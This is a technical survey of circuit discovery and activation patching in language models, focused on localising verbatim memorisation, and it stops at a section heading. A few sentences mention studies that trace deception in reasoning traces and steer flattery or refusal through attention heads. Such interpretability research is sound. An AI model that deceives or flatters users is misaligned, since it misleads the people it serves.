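# Finding circuits for memorisation and long-form behaviour in language models

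## Circuits, patching and verbatim memorisation defined

Circuit discovery is a family of methods for finding the few internal parts of a language model that produce a particular behaviour. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks into steps a person can follow. Researchers developed the methods on small tasks with a one-word answer, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. More recently they have turned to harder targets, such as verbatim memorisation, where a model recites training text word for word. They also study behaviour spread over a whole response, such as verse, flattery or deception, which can't be identified from any single word.

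### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. One run of the model from input to logits is called a forward pass. Generating text takes one forward pass per token. After each pass, the software picks a token, most simply the one with the highest logit, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again.

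Almost every current language model is a transformer, a network of stacked layers. At each token position a transformer keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream, which begins as an encoding of the token itself. Every layer adds something to it. Attention heads move information from earlier tokens to the current one. Each head has weights that determine which earlier positions it draws on (which it "attends to") and further weights that determine what it carries over. MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) transform the vector at each position separately, and many researchers regard them as the place where factual associations sit. In the notation of Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, the residual stream after layer $\ell$ is

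$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP layer and $a_{\ell j}$ the output of attention head $j$. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the stream into logits.

This running sum makes the model easy to draw as a graph. Each component adds its output to the same stream, so the input of any component is the sum of what all the earlier ones produced, and one can follow each term of that sum separately. The nodes of the graph are the attention heads and MLP layers. An edge from a node $u$ to a later node $v$ stands for $u$'s contribution to $v$'s input. GPT-2 small, the 2019 model used in much of the early work, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, yet Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, counted 32,491 edges in it. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, worked with 386,713 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct,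 which is still a very small model.

### What a circuit is

A circuit is a small part of this graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. To make that testable, Hanna and colleagues first define the task as a set of contrast pairs and a metric. A contrast pair is two closely matched inputs that lead to different outputs. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should be followed by "are", and "The key on the cabinet" by "is". Researchers usually call the two inputs clean and corrupted. The metric is a number that separates the two outcomes, here the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is".

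The test runs the model on the clean input while feeding corrupted values through every edge outside the proposed circuit. Let $i_e$ be 1 if edge $e$ is in the circuit and 0 if it is not. Let $z_u$ be the output of node $u$ in the current run and $z'_u$ its output when the model runs on the corrupted input. Each node $v$ then receives

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u$$

This is a clean run if the circuit includes every edge and a corrupted run if it includes none. The circuit is faithful if the metric stays close to its clean value even though the great majority of edges carry values from the corrupted sentence.

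Definitions usually add that a circuit should be minimal, meaning the smallest subgraph that passes the test. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) acknowledge in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that researchers in their field seldom show that no smaller subgraph exists. Merrill and Srivastava (2026) also use the term loosely in *The Point of No Return*, a study of deception, where they apply "circuit" to a set of attention heads, which is a list of nodes rather than a subgraph.

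Finding a circuit also does not show what it computes. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) distinguish localisation, which is finding the parts that matter, from explaining what those parts do. They define a behaviour partly by its dataset, because a description that fits one set of prompts may fail on another.

Even so, a circuit supports a stronger claim than a probe. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations (the numbers its components output) to predict some property, such as whether a statement is true. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Researchers have to intervene on the model to show that it does. In *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025) prefer circuits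 partly because other methods can pick up features that play no part in the output.

### Activation patching, step by step

The standard intervention is activation patching, which replaces a component's activation in one run with its activation from another run. The classic example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small identifies an indirect object. The correct next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The paper's main metric was the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so the logit difference is useful because it measures the choice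 between the two names separately from other possible next words.

Hanna and colleagues create the corrupted input by changing the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally". Neither Mary nor John is now repeated, so the model is about equally likely to predict either name, and the logit difference falls to roughly zero.

1. Run the model on the clean sentence and store the output of every component.
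2. Run it on the corrupted sentence and note the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite the output of one attention head with the stored clean output, and let all later layers recompute.
4. Compare. If the clean difference is 4.0, the corrupted one 0 and the patched one 1.0, that head's clean output alone restores a quarter of the behaviour.

Repeating the last two steps for every head gives a map of where the relevant information passes.

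Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run, and tests whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, and show why with a toy circuit of three components, A, B and C. If C gives the right output only when A and B are both right, noising A breaks the output, but denoising A does not restore it because B is still corrupted, so an experimenter using only denoising would miss A. If C needs only one of them to be right, denoising A restores the output, but noising A has no effect because B is still intact.

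Real models contain both arrangements. Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying the name only when the experimenter disables the usual heads. These backup heads make the usual ones look less important than they are.

Patching detects only what differs between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark. Swapping in activations from an Italian translation of the prompt would locate the components that track the language, but might not affect recall of the city. Ablation is a cruder alternative that removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or to an average value. It needs no second prompt, but it disturbs all the information the component carries. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy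 results, and instead used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, which preserve the grammar but not the information about which names appear.

By patching single paths between components and working backwards from the logits, they traced the task to 26 heads in seven groups. The three main groups are duplicate-token heads, S-inhibition heads (S for subject) and name-mover heads. Duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads direct the name-mover heads' attention away from the repeated name, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name. Other heads make the right answer less likely, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends the logit difference as a metric partly because it can detect them.

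Patching a component estimates its indirect effect, the part of the input's effect on the output that passes through that component. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, rederived this estimate from the statistical theory of mediation and found that it also includes interactions with other components, so a high score is not always due to one head alone.

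### Attribution patching and EAP-IG

Patching tests one component at a time, which is slow when the components are edges. ACDC, an automated procedure that Arthur Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, goes through the graph and keeps the edges whose corruption changes the metric by more than a chosen threshold. Wu and Barez needed about five hours on one A100, a data-centre chip, to run it on a single prompt in GPT-2 Large.

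Attribution patching replaces these experiments with an estimate from calculus. Take a loss $L$, which can simply be the metric with its sign flipped, and treat it as a function of the value $z$ that some component passes on. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

$$L(z') \approx L(z) + (z'-z)^\top \nabla L(z)$$

so the last term approximates the change in loss from corrupting that value. For an edge from $u$ to $v$ the score is

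$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $\nabla_v L(s)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $v$'s input, taken on the clean input $s$. The first factor captures how much $u$'s output differs between the two sentences, and the second how sensitive the loss is to what $v$ receives. One forward pass on the corrupted input and one forward and backward pass on the clean input supply the numbers for every edge at once.

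This method is called edge attribution patching (EAP). In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) found that it identified circuits better and faster than ACDC. The better performance is surprising, as they note, because EAP only approximates the quantity that ACDC measures.

The slope at a single point can mislead, though. For example, the metric might equal $4z$ while a component's activation $z$ is below 1, and stay at 4 from there on. If $z$ is 2 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one, corrupting the component lowers the metric from 4 to 0. But the EAP score is zero, because the gradient at $z=2$ is zero.

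Hanna and colleagues repaired this with integrated gradients, a technique from earlier work on which input words influence a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points on the straight line between the corrupted and the clean input:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_v L\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{K}(x-x')\right)$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the embeddings of the clean and corrupted inputs (the vectors that encode their tokens), and $K$ is the number of steps. Five steps were enough in their experiments. The blending has to happen in the embeddings because no token lies 40% of the way from "John" to "Sally".

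If the loss differs between the two ends of the line, its slope must be non-zero somewhere in between, and the average slope over the line will usually be non-zero too. In the imagined case, if $z$ moves evenly along the line, the five points are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The loss has slope −4 at the first two and 0 at the other three, which averages to −1.6. Multiplying by $z'-z=-2$ gives an estimated rise in loss of 3.2. The true rise is 4, so the estimate is rough, but the edge no longer drops out of the ranking.

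EAP-IG also allows a more general loss, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which suits any task because it measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Plain EAP would give every edge a score of zero with this loss, because an unpatched model on the clean input has zero divergence from itself and the gradient there is also zero. On six one-token tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found EAP-IG circuits at least as faithful as EAP circuits, though circuits from direct patching were more faithful than both on some tasks.

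EAP and EAP-IG remain in wide use. As *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains, both require a corrupted input that lines up with the clean one. This is easy to provide when the corrupted input is the same sentence with one name changed. It is much less obvious what the corrupted version of a recited paragraph or a poem should be.

### Scoring a circuit

Edge scores yield a ranking. The researcher keeps some number of high-scoring edges, runs the model with everything else corrupted, and asks how much of the behaviour survives. Since metrics have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues normalise the answer:

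$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}$$

where $b$ is the whole model's score on clean inputs, $b'$ its score on corrupted inputs, and $m$ the score of the circuit alone. Suppose the logit difference is 4.0 on clean sentences and 0 on corrupted ones, and the circuit alone reaches 3.4. Its faithfulness is (3.4 − 0)/(4.0 − 0) = 0.85. Subtracting $b'$ matters. Had the corrupted sentences already scored 2.0, the same 3.4 would be worth only 1.4/2.0, or 0.70, because the model gets the first two points without any help from the circuit.

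Hanna and colleagues aimed to recover at least 85% of the model's performance with 1–2% of its edges, and Lasy and colleagues later adopted the 85% threshold for memorisation. The measured percentage is less exact than it looks, because it depends on how the experimenter corrupts the rest of the model. The usual workflow also averages edge scores over all examples of a task and returns one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) objects that no step in this workflow checks whether the model handles all the examples in the same way. That may be harmless for sentences from a template, but memorised passages have less in common with one another.

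### What counts as memorised

Memorisation is usually defined by a test of the model's output. A sequence is k-extractable if the model, given the $k$ tokens that precede it in the training data, generates it exactly. Lasy and colleagues trace the idea to work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues on extracting training examples from language models. In this report, a sequence is memorised if it is k-extractable.

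The memorisation score gives partial credit. Let $g_1,\dots,g_n$ be the tokens the model generates, always taking the most probable one, and $t_1,\dots,t_n$ the tokens of the true continuation. Then

$$\text{memorisation score}=\frac{\text{number of positions } j \text{ with } g_j=t_j}{n}$$

which is the share of positions where the two agree. A model that matches 40 of 50 tokens scores 0.8. The comparison goes position by position, so it can be harsh: one extra word near the start shifts everything after it, and a nearly perfect recitation may score close to zero. For that reason some researchers add looser measures of overlap.

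The prompt length $k$ also matters. A short prompt has many reasonable continuations, so failure to produce the original one proves little, while a very long prompt can make the task trivial. Most studies use 30 to 50 tokens. Lasy and colleagues gave GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages from its training data and compared its next 50 with the original. Of about 16 million passages, 4,047 matched perfectly, or roughly one in four thousand. The definition does not exclude guessable continuations, so a passage that ends in a stock formula can pass because any competent model would write the same thing.

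Recalling a fact differs from reciting a memorised sequence. A model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" may have been trained on thousands of sentences containing that fact, and it can often still give the answer when the question is worded differently. A memorised sequence is tied to one wording, so changing the opening tokens may be enough to stop the model from reproducing it.

Memorisation also differs from copying from the prompt. Transformers have a well-studied mechanism for copying, the induction head. If token A appeared earlier, followed by B, and A now appears again, an induction head finds the position after the first A and raises the logit of B. It relies on an earlier head that marks each position with the preceding token. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues illustrate this with a pop lyric in which the phrase "I missed you so bad" occurs twice. Their two-layer model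 can only copy the phrase from the prompt, so it predicts "much" after the first "so" and "bad" after the second. The far larger GPT-NeoX-20B has memorised the song and, with enough context, can predict "bad" the first time. At the second "bad", an observer cannot tell from the output alone whether a model copied the word or recalled it. Studies of memorisation therefore need prompts that do not already contain the answer.

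### Why long outputs are harder

Everything so far has relied on one forward pass and one answer token. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 forward passes, each with logits that depend on the tokens the model has already produced. A patch in the first pass can change the first word. The patched and unpatched runs then continue different texts, so comparing them position by position makes little sense. A logit difference, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", is also hard to use as the metric, because no token stands for "this reply is in verse".

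In the first version of *Query Circuits*, from September 2025, Wu and Barez wrote that their method, like all existing ones, dealt only with single-token outputs, and that no study had fully solved how to attribute a longer generation to components across many forward passes. They kept the statement in the version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

Later work partly avoids the problem. One approach is teacher forcing, in which the model scores a fixed text token by token instead of generating its own. Every run then uses the same words, and the scores add up to a single number that has a gradient. *Beyond Importance* (2026) gives a formula of this kind, which takes the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a wrong alternative and sums this difference over the positions of an answer. The formula is only a theoretical extension there, because the dataset contained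 only one-token answers. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tested whole responses in *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*. They used pairs of contrasting long replies to find the attention heads that carry a behaviour such as refusal or flattery, and then controlled the behaviour through those heads.

Another approach is to find the few tokens that matter and treat each as a one-token task. Lasy and colleagues did this for memorisation at the point where a shortened prompt stops producing the memorised text. Nguyen and colleagues did it for step-by-step logical reasoning, and found that most tokens in a chain of reasoning are close to certain and reflect little more than syntax, while the uncertain ones mark decisions, such as which premise to use next. At each kind of decision, patching about 3% of the heads restored most of the clean behaviour. Merrill and Srivastava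 work with sentences instead. They cut a reasoning trace after a given sentence, sample many continuations, and count how many end in deception.

This work doesn't quite overturn what Wu and Barez wrote. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, like Merrill and Srivastava, identify sets of heads, and Nguyen and colleagues find theirs one decision token at a time. The field still lacks an edge-level circuit for a long, freely generated response, with a faithfulness score for the whole response.

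## Where memorised text is stored

If a model can recite a passage word for word, its weights must contain the passage in some form, because nothing else carries over from training. Storage localisation is the search for those weights. Researchers look for a small set of weights or components whose removal stops the model from reciting the passage but otherwise leaves it working much as before.

Finding the computation that retrieves a passage is a different task from finding the weights that store it. Retrieval happens in activations, which change with every prompt and token position, while the weights stay the same. A component can be essential to retrieval without storing any of the text, so disabling it can stop recitation and leave the text in the weights. Most experiments in this area record only whether recitation stops, which doesn't show whether the text was erased or only its retrieval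 was blocked.

### Gradients in GPT-Neo 125M

*Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of memorisation of whole paragraphs. Like Lasy and colleagues after them, the researchers used GPT-Neo 125M with 50-token prompts and 50-token continuations. They took their paragraphs from the Pile, the model's public training set, and scored each continuation by exact match, the number of correct tokens before the first error. Of 13,450 paragraphs, 442 reached the maximum score of 50 and counted as memorised, while 12,422 scored 10 or less and counted as not memorised. The memorised examples in the paper are mostly web boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up forms and a trademark notice from Major League Baseball.

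Stoehr and colleagues first asked which words in the prompt trigger the recitation. They replaced one token at a time with a random token and let the model generate again. In one paragraph, changing the word "email" cut the exact match by 45 tokens, even though it came about 20 tokens before the generated text. The model still wrote mostly grammatical text, for example a description of a newsletter instead of the newsletter's terms of use. On average, though, changing one token disturbed memorised paragraphs less than non-memorised ones.

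To find the weights involved, they computed the loss $L$ on the last 50 tokens, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, and took its gradient with respect to every weight. Each weight matrix then received an attribution score:

$$s_{\ell,c} = \max_d \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_{\ell,c,d}}\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the layer, $c$ is the matrix within it, and $d$ is the position of a single weight in that matrix. A high score means that a small change to at least one weight in the matrix would greatly change the loss.

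Non-memorised paragraphs had larger gradients overall, as expected for text to which the model assigns a lower probability. The paper is inconsistent about the lower layers. According to the main text, memorised paragraphs have more gradient there, but according to the accompanying figure's caption, they have lower absolute gradients there. A supplementary figure helps reconcile the two by showing that memorised paragraphs have less gradient in total, but that a larger share of it tends to be in the lower layers.

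Stoehr and colleagues then looked for weights that matter to memorised text in particular. They used a contrastive objective, which training tries to minimise:

$$-L(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(x^{N};\theta,\theta_0)$$

The first term makes a memorised paragraph $x^M$ less likely. The second is the KL divergence between the predictions of the changed weights $\theta$ and the original weights $\theta_0$ on a batch of non-memorised paragraphs $x^N$, so it penalises side effects. Tuning only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients under this objective, for ten training steps, removed more of the memorised text and did less harm to the other paragraphs than tuning all the weights. Tuning a random 0.1% did not work. Overwriting the memorised paragraphs with alternative continuations was harder than removing them.

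The experiment shows that changing a few weights is enough to disrupt recitation. It is weaker evidence that the text is stored in those weights, because the same objective was used to select and train them. Weights chosen for their steep gradients will respond more to ten training steps than random ones. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) objects more generally that a successful edit at some location does not show that the location is necessary for the behaviour, or even the best place to edit.

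A random control may also be less informative than it seems. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 attention heads in Alpaca-7B that seemed to encode truthfulness. Adding a simple steering vector at those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when Wang and Veitch optimised the edits, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. They also edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits were as effective as fine-tuning the whole model. The random heads had failed earlier only because the edit was poor, and ten training steps on a random 0.1% of weights might have failed for a similar reason.

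### A head that attends to rare words

The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) stood out under both the ordinary loss and the contrastive objective. This matrix helps to determine what the head carries over from earlier tokens. When the model generates its first new token, the head attends mainly to distinctive words in the prompt, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email". Most other heads in the layer favour punctuation and common words. Stoehr and colleagues ranked the tokens of each paragraph by their frequency in the dataset and added up the attention that each head gave to each rank. For head 2, attention and frequency had a correlation of −0.97.

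They suggest that the model may compute a signature of each paragraph as a "bag of its rare words" and use it to look up the rest. If so, head 2 helps to form the query, and the text is stored elsewhere. The attention data fit this reading, because they cover every paragraph in the dataset and only about 3% of those are memorised, so the head's preference for rare words isn't specific to recitation.

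In an appendix, Stoehr and colleagues also report a patching experiment on 50 paragraphs. They swapped activations between the memorised prompt and its perturbed version at the position of the changed word, in both directions, and measured the effect on the first token where the two continuations differ. Patching pointed to different components than the gradients had. They acknowledge this in their discussion of related work, but in their limitations section they describe the methods as pointing to similar components. Neither method is necessarily wrong. Patching at a changed word follows information about that word through the network, while a weight's gradient measures how sensitive the loss is to that weight. If the model processes the cue in one place and stores the text in another, the two methods could easily give different results.

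### Early layers in idioms and mislabelled examples

Early layers had already looked important for idioms, a much shorter kind of memorised text. In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) collected 814 idioms whose last word is hard to guess without knowing the phrase. For example, a model that has never seen "crying over spilt milk" might just as easily predict "wine" or "water". They applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer to get a provisional ranking of all possible next words at each depth.

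Haviv and colleagues found that GPT-2 and BERT recall memorised idioms in two phases. In the first, candidate promotion, the right word rises to the top of the ranking while its probability stays close to zero. In the second, confidence boosting, its probability climbs steeply in the upper layers. In GPT-2 large, the probability stayed below 0.1 until layer 20 and ended above 0.6.

They then took 100 idioms that GPT-2 medium had memorised and zeroed most of the MLP output in up to three neighbouring layers. Interventions in the lower layers often changed the predicted word, and those in the upper layers rarely did. At the first layer, the prediction changed for every idiom. Haviv and colleagues conclude that the model stores and retrieves memorised information in its early layers. But they didn't test the interventions on ordinary text, so those at the first layer could have disrupted either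 recall of the idioms or language processing in general.

In *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?*, Dankers and Titov (2024) suggest another reason early layers look important. They fine-tuned four 12-layer models, including GPT-Neo 125M, on 12 classification tasks such as judging the sentiment of film reviews. They gave 15% of the training examples wrong labels, which the models could learn only by memorising them.

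Dankers and Titov also checked their localisation methods in a control experiment in which only two known layers could learn the wrong labels. Swapping in layers from a model trained on the correct labels was very accurate, and so was resetting layers and retraining them on the correctly labelled examples. The layer ranked first by gradients was correct just over 60% of the time, compared with one in six by chance. They therefore advise against relying on gradients alone, which is a reason for caution about the GPT-Neo results too.

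In the main experiment, memorisation was spread across the network. Changing any single layer usually undid less than 15% of it, and in the two tasks studied most closely, fully reversing it required changing 7 to 10 of the 12 layers. Changing early layers generally had more effect, though this varied by task. The model's representation of a mislabelled example drifted gradually through the layers from the true class towards the false one. Intervening early works better because the representation has not yet moved far, which would hold even if early layers stored no more than later ones. A wrong label is much simpler to memorise than a paragraph, but the same reasoning may apply to recitation, because disrupting an early layer affects the input of every layer above it.

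### Testing the methods on known storage sites

Methods for locating stored text normally can't be checked against a correct answer. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) addresses this with two benchmarks, both concerning neurons in the MLP layers. An MLP neuron's incoming weights determine when it is active, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the residual stream.

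The INJ benchmark tests localisation methods on memories placed in known neurons. Chang and colleagues took 156 sentences about things that became prominent in 2021, after the models' training data ended, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the neurons and trained only those neurons' outgoing weights until the model had memorised the sentence. A localisation method's score is the share of these neurons that it correctly identifies.

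The DEL benchmark uses text that models memorised in ordinary training. It has 105 passages for GPT-2 XL and 505 for each of two models from Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. The method being tested identifies the neurons responsible for one passage, and the experimenters set them to zero. They then measure accuracy, the share of tokens the model predicts correctly under teacher forcing, on that passage and on all the other memorised ones. A good method should erase the target passage without affecting the others.

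The comparison covers five methods. Activations ranks neurons by the size of what they add to the output. Zero-out removes neurons one at a time and measures how much worse the recitation becomes. Integrated gradients adds up gradients as the neurons' activations rise from zero to their normal values. Slimming and Hard Concrete each learn a mask that switches off as many neurons as possible while the model still recites the passage, and Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards fully on or fully off. The table gives the results for Pythia-2.8B when each method selects 0.5% of the neurons in each layer and the injected sentence occupies 0.1% of all neurons.

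| Method | INJ: injected neurons found | DEL: accuracy lost on the target | DEL: accuracy lost on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 86.7% | 53.2% | 10.5% |
| Slimming | 73.9% | 45.1% | 7.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 30.2% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Zero-out | 26.6% | 25.9% | 2.5% |
| Activations | 52.5% | 25.5% | 6.1% |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

On both benchmarks, all five methods do far better than chance and the two mask-learning methods do best. The rest of the ranking is less stable. The Activations method came last at deleting text from this model but found many more of the injected neurons than integrated gradients did, so Chang and colleagues slightly overstate the agreement when they describe the whole ranking as consistent. Still, the methods that were best at finding a known storage site also chose the neurons whose removal did the most damage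 to real memories. This gives some support to using deletion as evidence of storage, at least within MLP layers.

The most effective methods were also the least selective. In Pythia-6.9B, removing the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete made the model lose 57.7% of the target passage's tokens and 14.7% of the tokens in other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, the removals often damaged recall of related text. Removing the neurons for one postal address made recall of other addresses worse, and there was similar interference among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues could not tell whether the method was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages.

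They also compared ways of distributing about 300 deleted neurons across GPT-2 XL. Spreading the deletions over 47 layers erased a passage better than concentrating them in any single layer except the bottom one. Deleting neurons in the bottom layer was effective but also badly damaged the other memorised passages. General damage is therefore a plausible explanation for the idiom result at the first layer. Neither benchmark can test a claim about an attention head, because Chang and colleagues assumed that the MLP layers hold the memories and searched only there.

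### How memorised text enters the weights

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia models both during and at the end of training. They divided memorised passages into recited ones, which occur more than five times in the training data, and recollected ones, which occur five times or fewer. For each model they took 32 passages of each kind, plus control groups of the same size made up of passages the model had not memorised. They tested for memorisation using 32-token prompts and continuations.

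Every training step changes the weights a little, and with them the loss on a given passage $x$. Eichin and colleagues break this change into a sum of contributions. Each training sequence in the batch makes one, and so does weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. A contribution has the form

$$I = -\lVert \Phi(x)\rVert\;\lVert u\rVert\;\cos(\Phi(x),u)$$

where $u$ is that source's part of the update, which the optimiser subtracts from the weights. $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on $x$, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new. EAP-IG averages gradients in a similar way, but over inputs instead of weights. The three factors are the passage's sensitivity to changes in the weights, the size of the update, and the alignment between the two directions. Positive alignment lowers the loss, so the model learns the passage. Negative alignment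 raises it, so the model forgets. Since the whole expression is a sum over individual weights, one can also calculate it for a single layer or a single weight.

The published checkpoints do not include the optimiser's internal state, so the study simulated one update without momentum at each checkpoint, with the passages inserted into the batch. In Pythia-1B, the alignment between a passage and the update from its own occurrence was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited passages, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. For recited passages, alignment with the updates from other training data was negative and kept falling. The rest of training was steadily erasing these passages, which would explain why they have to be repeated in the training data. This erosion was much weaker for recollected passages. Both learning and the erosion of recited passages were strongest in the lower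 layers.

To test whether these scores identify where the memories are stored, Eichin and colleagues ranked weights by how much they had contributed to learning the 64 memorised passages, then set the top ones to zero in the finished model. In Pythia-1B, zeroing fewer than 20,000 weights, or 0.002% of those outside the embeddings, stopped the recitation with only a modest effect on control text. The input embeddings had received the largest updates, but zeroing them damaged ordinary predictions as fast as it damaged recitation, so Eichin and colleagues don't treat them as a store. Although alignment was highest in the MLP layers, most of the weights selected for ablation were in attention layers.

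That led them to zero every attention head in three layers, one at a time. Zeroing most heads had little effect, but zeroing head 0 in layer 0, the first layer, left only 5 recited passages and 1 recollected passage intact out of 64. The search found a single head with this kind of effect in models of up to 1B parameters, but not in models of 1.4B or more.

Eichin and colleagues' finding resembles the GPT-Neo study less closely than they suggest. They describe that study as removing memorisation by fine-tuning one attention head, but Stoehr and colleagues tuned the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, wherever they were, and did not report tuning head 2 by itself. The two heads are also in different layers.

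### Storage or cue-reading

Removing a head can stop recitation even if the head doesn't store the text, because it may only read the cue. For example, an early head might gather the distinctive words of the prompt, and MLP weights in later layers might turn that combination into the next words of the passage. Without the head, the later layers never receive the combination, so recitation stops even though every weight that encodes the text is intact.

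For a head in the first layer, the architecture itself makes cue-reading more likely, because the residual stream there still encodes only the token at each position. Leaving aside normalisation, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W e_j$$

where $e_j$ is the encoding of token $j$, $W$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $A_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Such a head can hold associations between pairs of tokens, for instance that "York" often follows "New". It cannot recognise a phrase as such, because no earlier layer has put one together. To continue a particular passage for 32 tokens, the model needs later layers to combine what the head delivers.

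The breadth of head 0's effect also suggests that it is a general-purpose reader of the prompt rather than a store of passages. Intervening on it disabled recall of nearly all 64 passages at once, and Eichin and colleagues call it part of a shared mechanism. The neurons that Chang and colleagues deleted, by contrast, affected their target passage much more than others, as one would expect if they held something specific to it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a single compact store for every passage could also explain head 0's effect, but a general-purpose reader is the simpler explanation.

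Some of the effect may come from general damage to the model rather than loss of memorised text. Zeroing head 0 raised the loss on control text by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The test for memorisation is also strict, since one wrong token in 32 counts as a failure. If general damage caused an error on one token in twenty, and the errors were independent, only $0.95^{32}$, or 19%, of the recitations would still pass. With an error on one token in ten, about 3% would pass.

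Even setting a single MLP neuron to zero doesn't show which of its weights store a memory, because this disables both the incoming weights that respond to a cue and the outgoing weights that write part of the answer. In the INJ benchmark, the memory is in the outgoing weights because the experimenters put it there. For text that a model memorised in ordinary training, the memory could be in either set.

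To test whether the head stores the text or only supplies the cue for reciting it, an experimenter could disable the head and prompt the model with a much longer stretch of the passage, which might supply the cue another way. If recitation resumed, the text would have to be stored elsewhere. Neither Stoehr and colleagues nor Eichin and colleagues report such a test.

Cue-reading may also explain why studies disagree about which layers matter. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) notes that some work emphasises the early layers, whereas one experiment reduced recitation by disabling attention in the highest ones. Both can be right if recitation depends on a series of steps from the prompt to the output, because disrupting any step would stop it. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, suppressed recitation by pruning different sets of heads and concluded that memorisation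 is distributed across attention, but those heads may only have been passing the cue along. To find out what each component contributes, researchers have to trace what it receives and where its output goes, which the edge-level circuits that Lasy and colleagues looked for are meant to show.

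## Circuits that start and continue a memorised passage

A model that recites a passage has to start it and then continue it, which may be different jobs. It starts by producing the passage's next word at a point where other words would fit just as well, and continues by producing the word after that, once part of the passage is in the prompt. In June 2025, Lasy and colleagues looked for a circuit for each job in GPT-Neo-125M. They concluded that the circuits for starting a recitation can also continue it, but the circuits for continuing can't start it. Their measurements support part of this conclusion, but it is not clear that the starting circuit has anything to do with memory.

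### Finding the divergence point

The study began with the 4,047 Wikipedia passages that the model continues perfectly from a 50-token prompt. Lasy and colleagues shortened each prompt step by step, let the model generate again, and compared the result with the original text using BLEU, a machine translation measure that scores two texts from 0 to 1 by the short word sequences they share. An inserted word lowers BLEU less than it lowers the memorisation score. The divergence point is where BLEU drops sharply (the threshold was 0.3) because the model has stopped following the article.

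One example is an article about Franz Beckert, "who competed in the 1936 Summer Olympics". In the training data, the article's references and a category line for people born in 1907 come next. Given the shortened prompt, the model instead writes that Beckert was born in Berlin, and its continuation has a BLEU score of 0.02.

Given a prompt cut at this point, the model writes something new, but it returns to the memorised text if the experimenter adds the article's next token. Lasy and colleagues call such prompts "potentially memorized" and built two datasets of contrast pairs from them.

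### Two datasets

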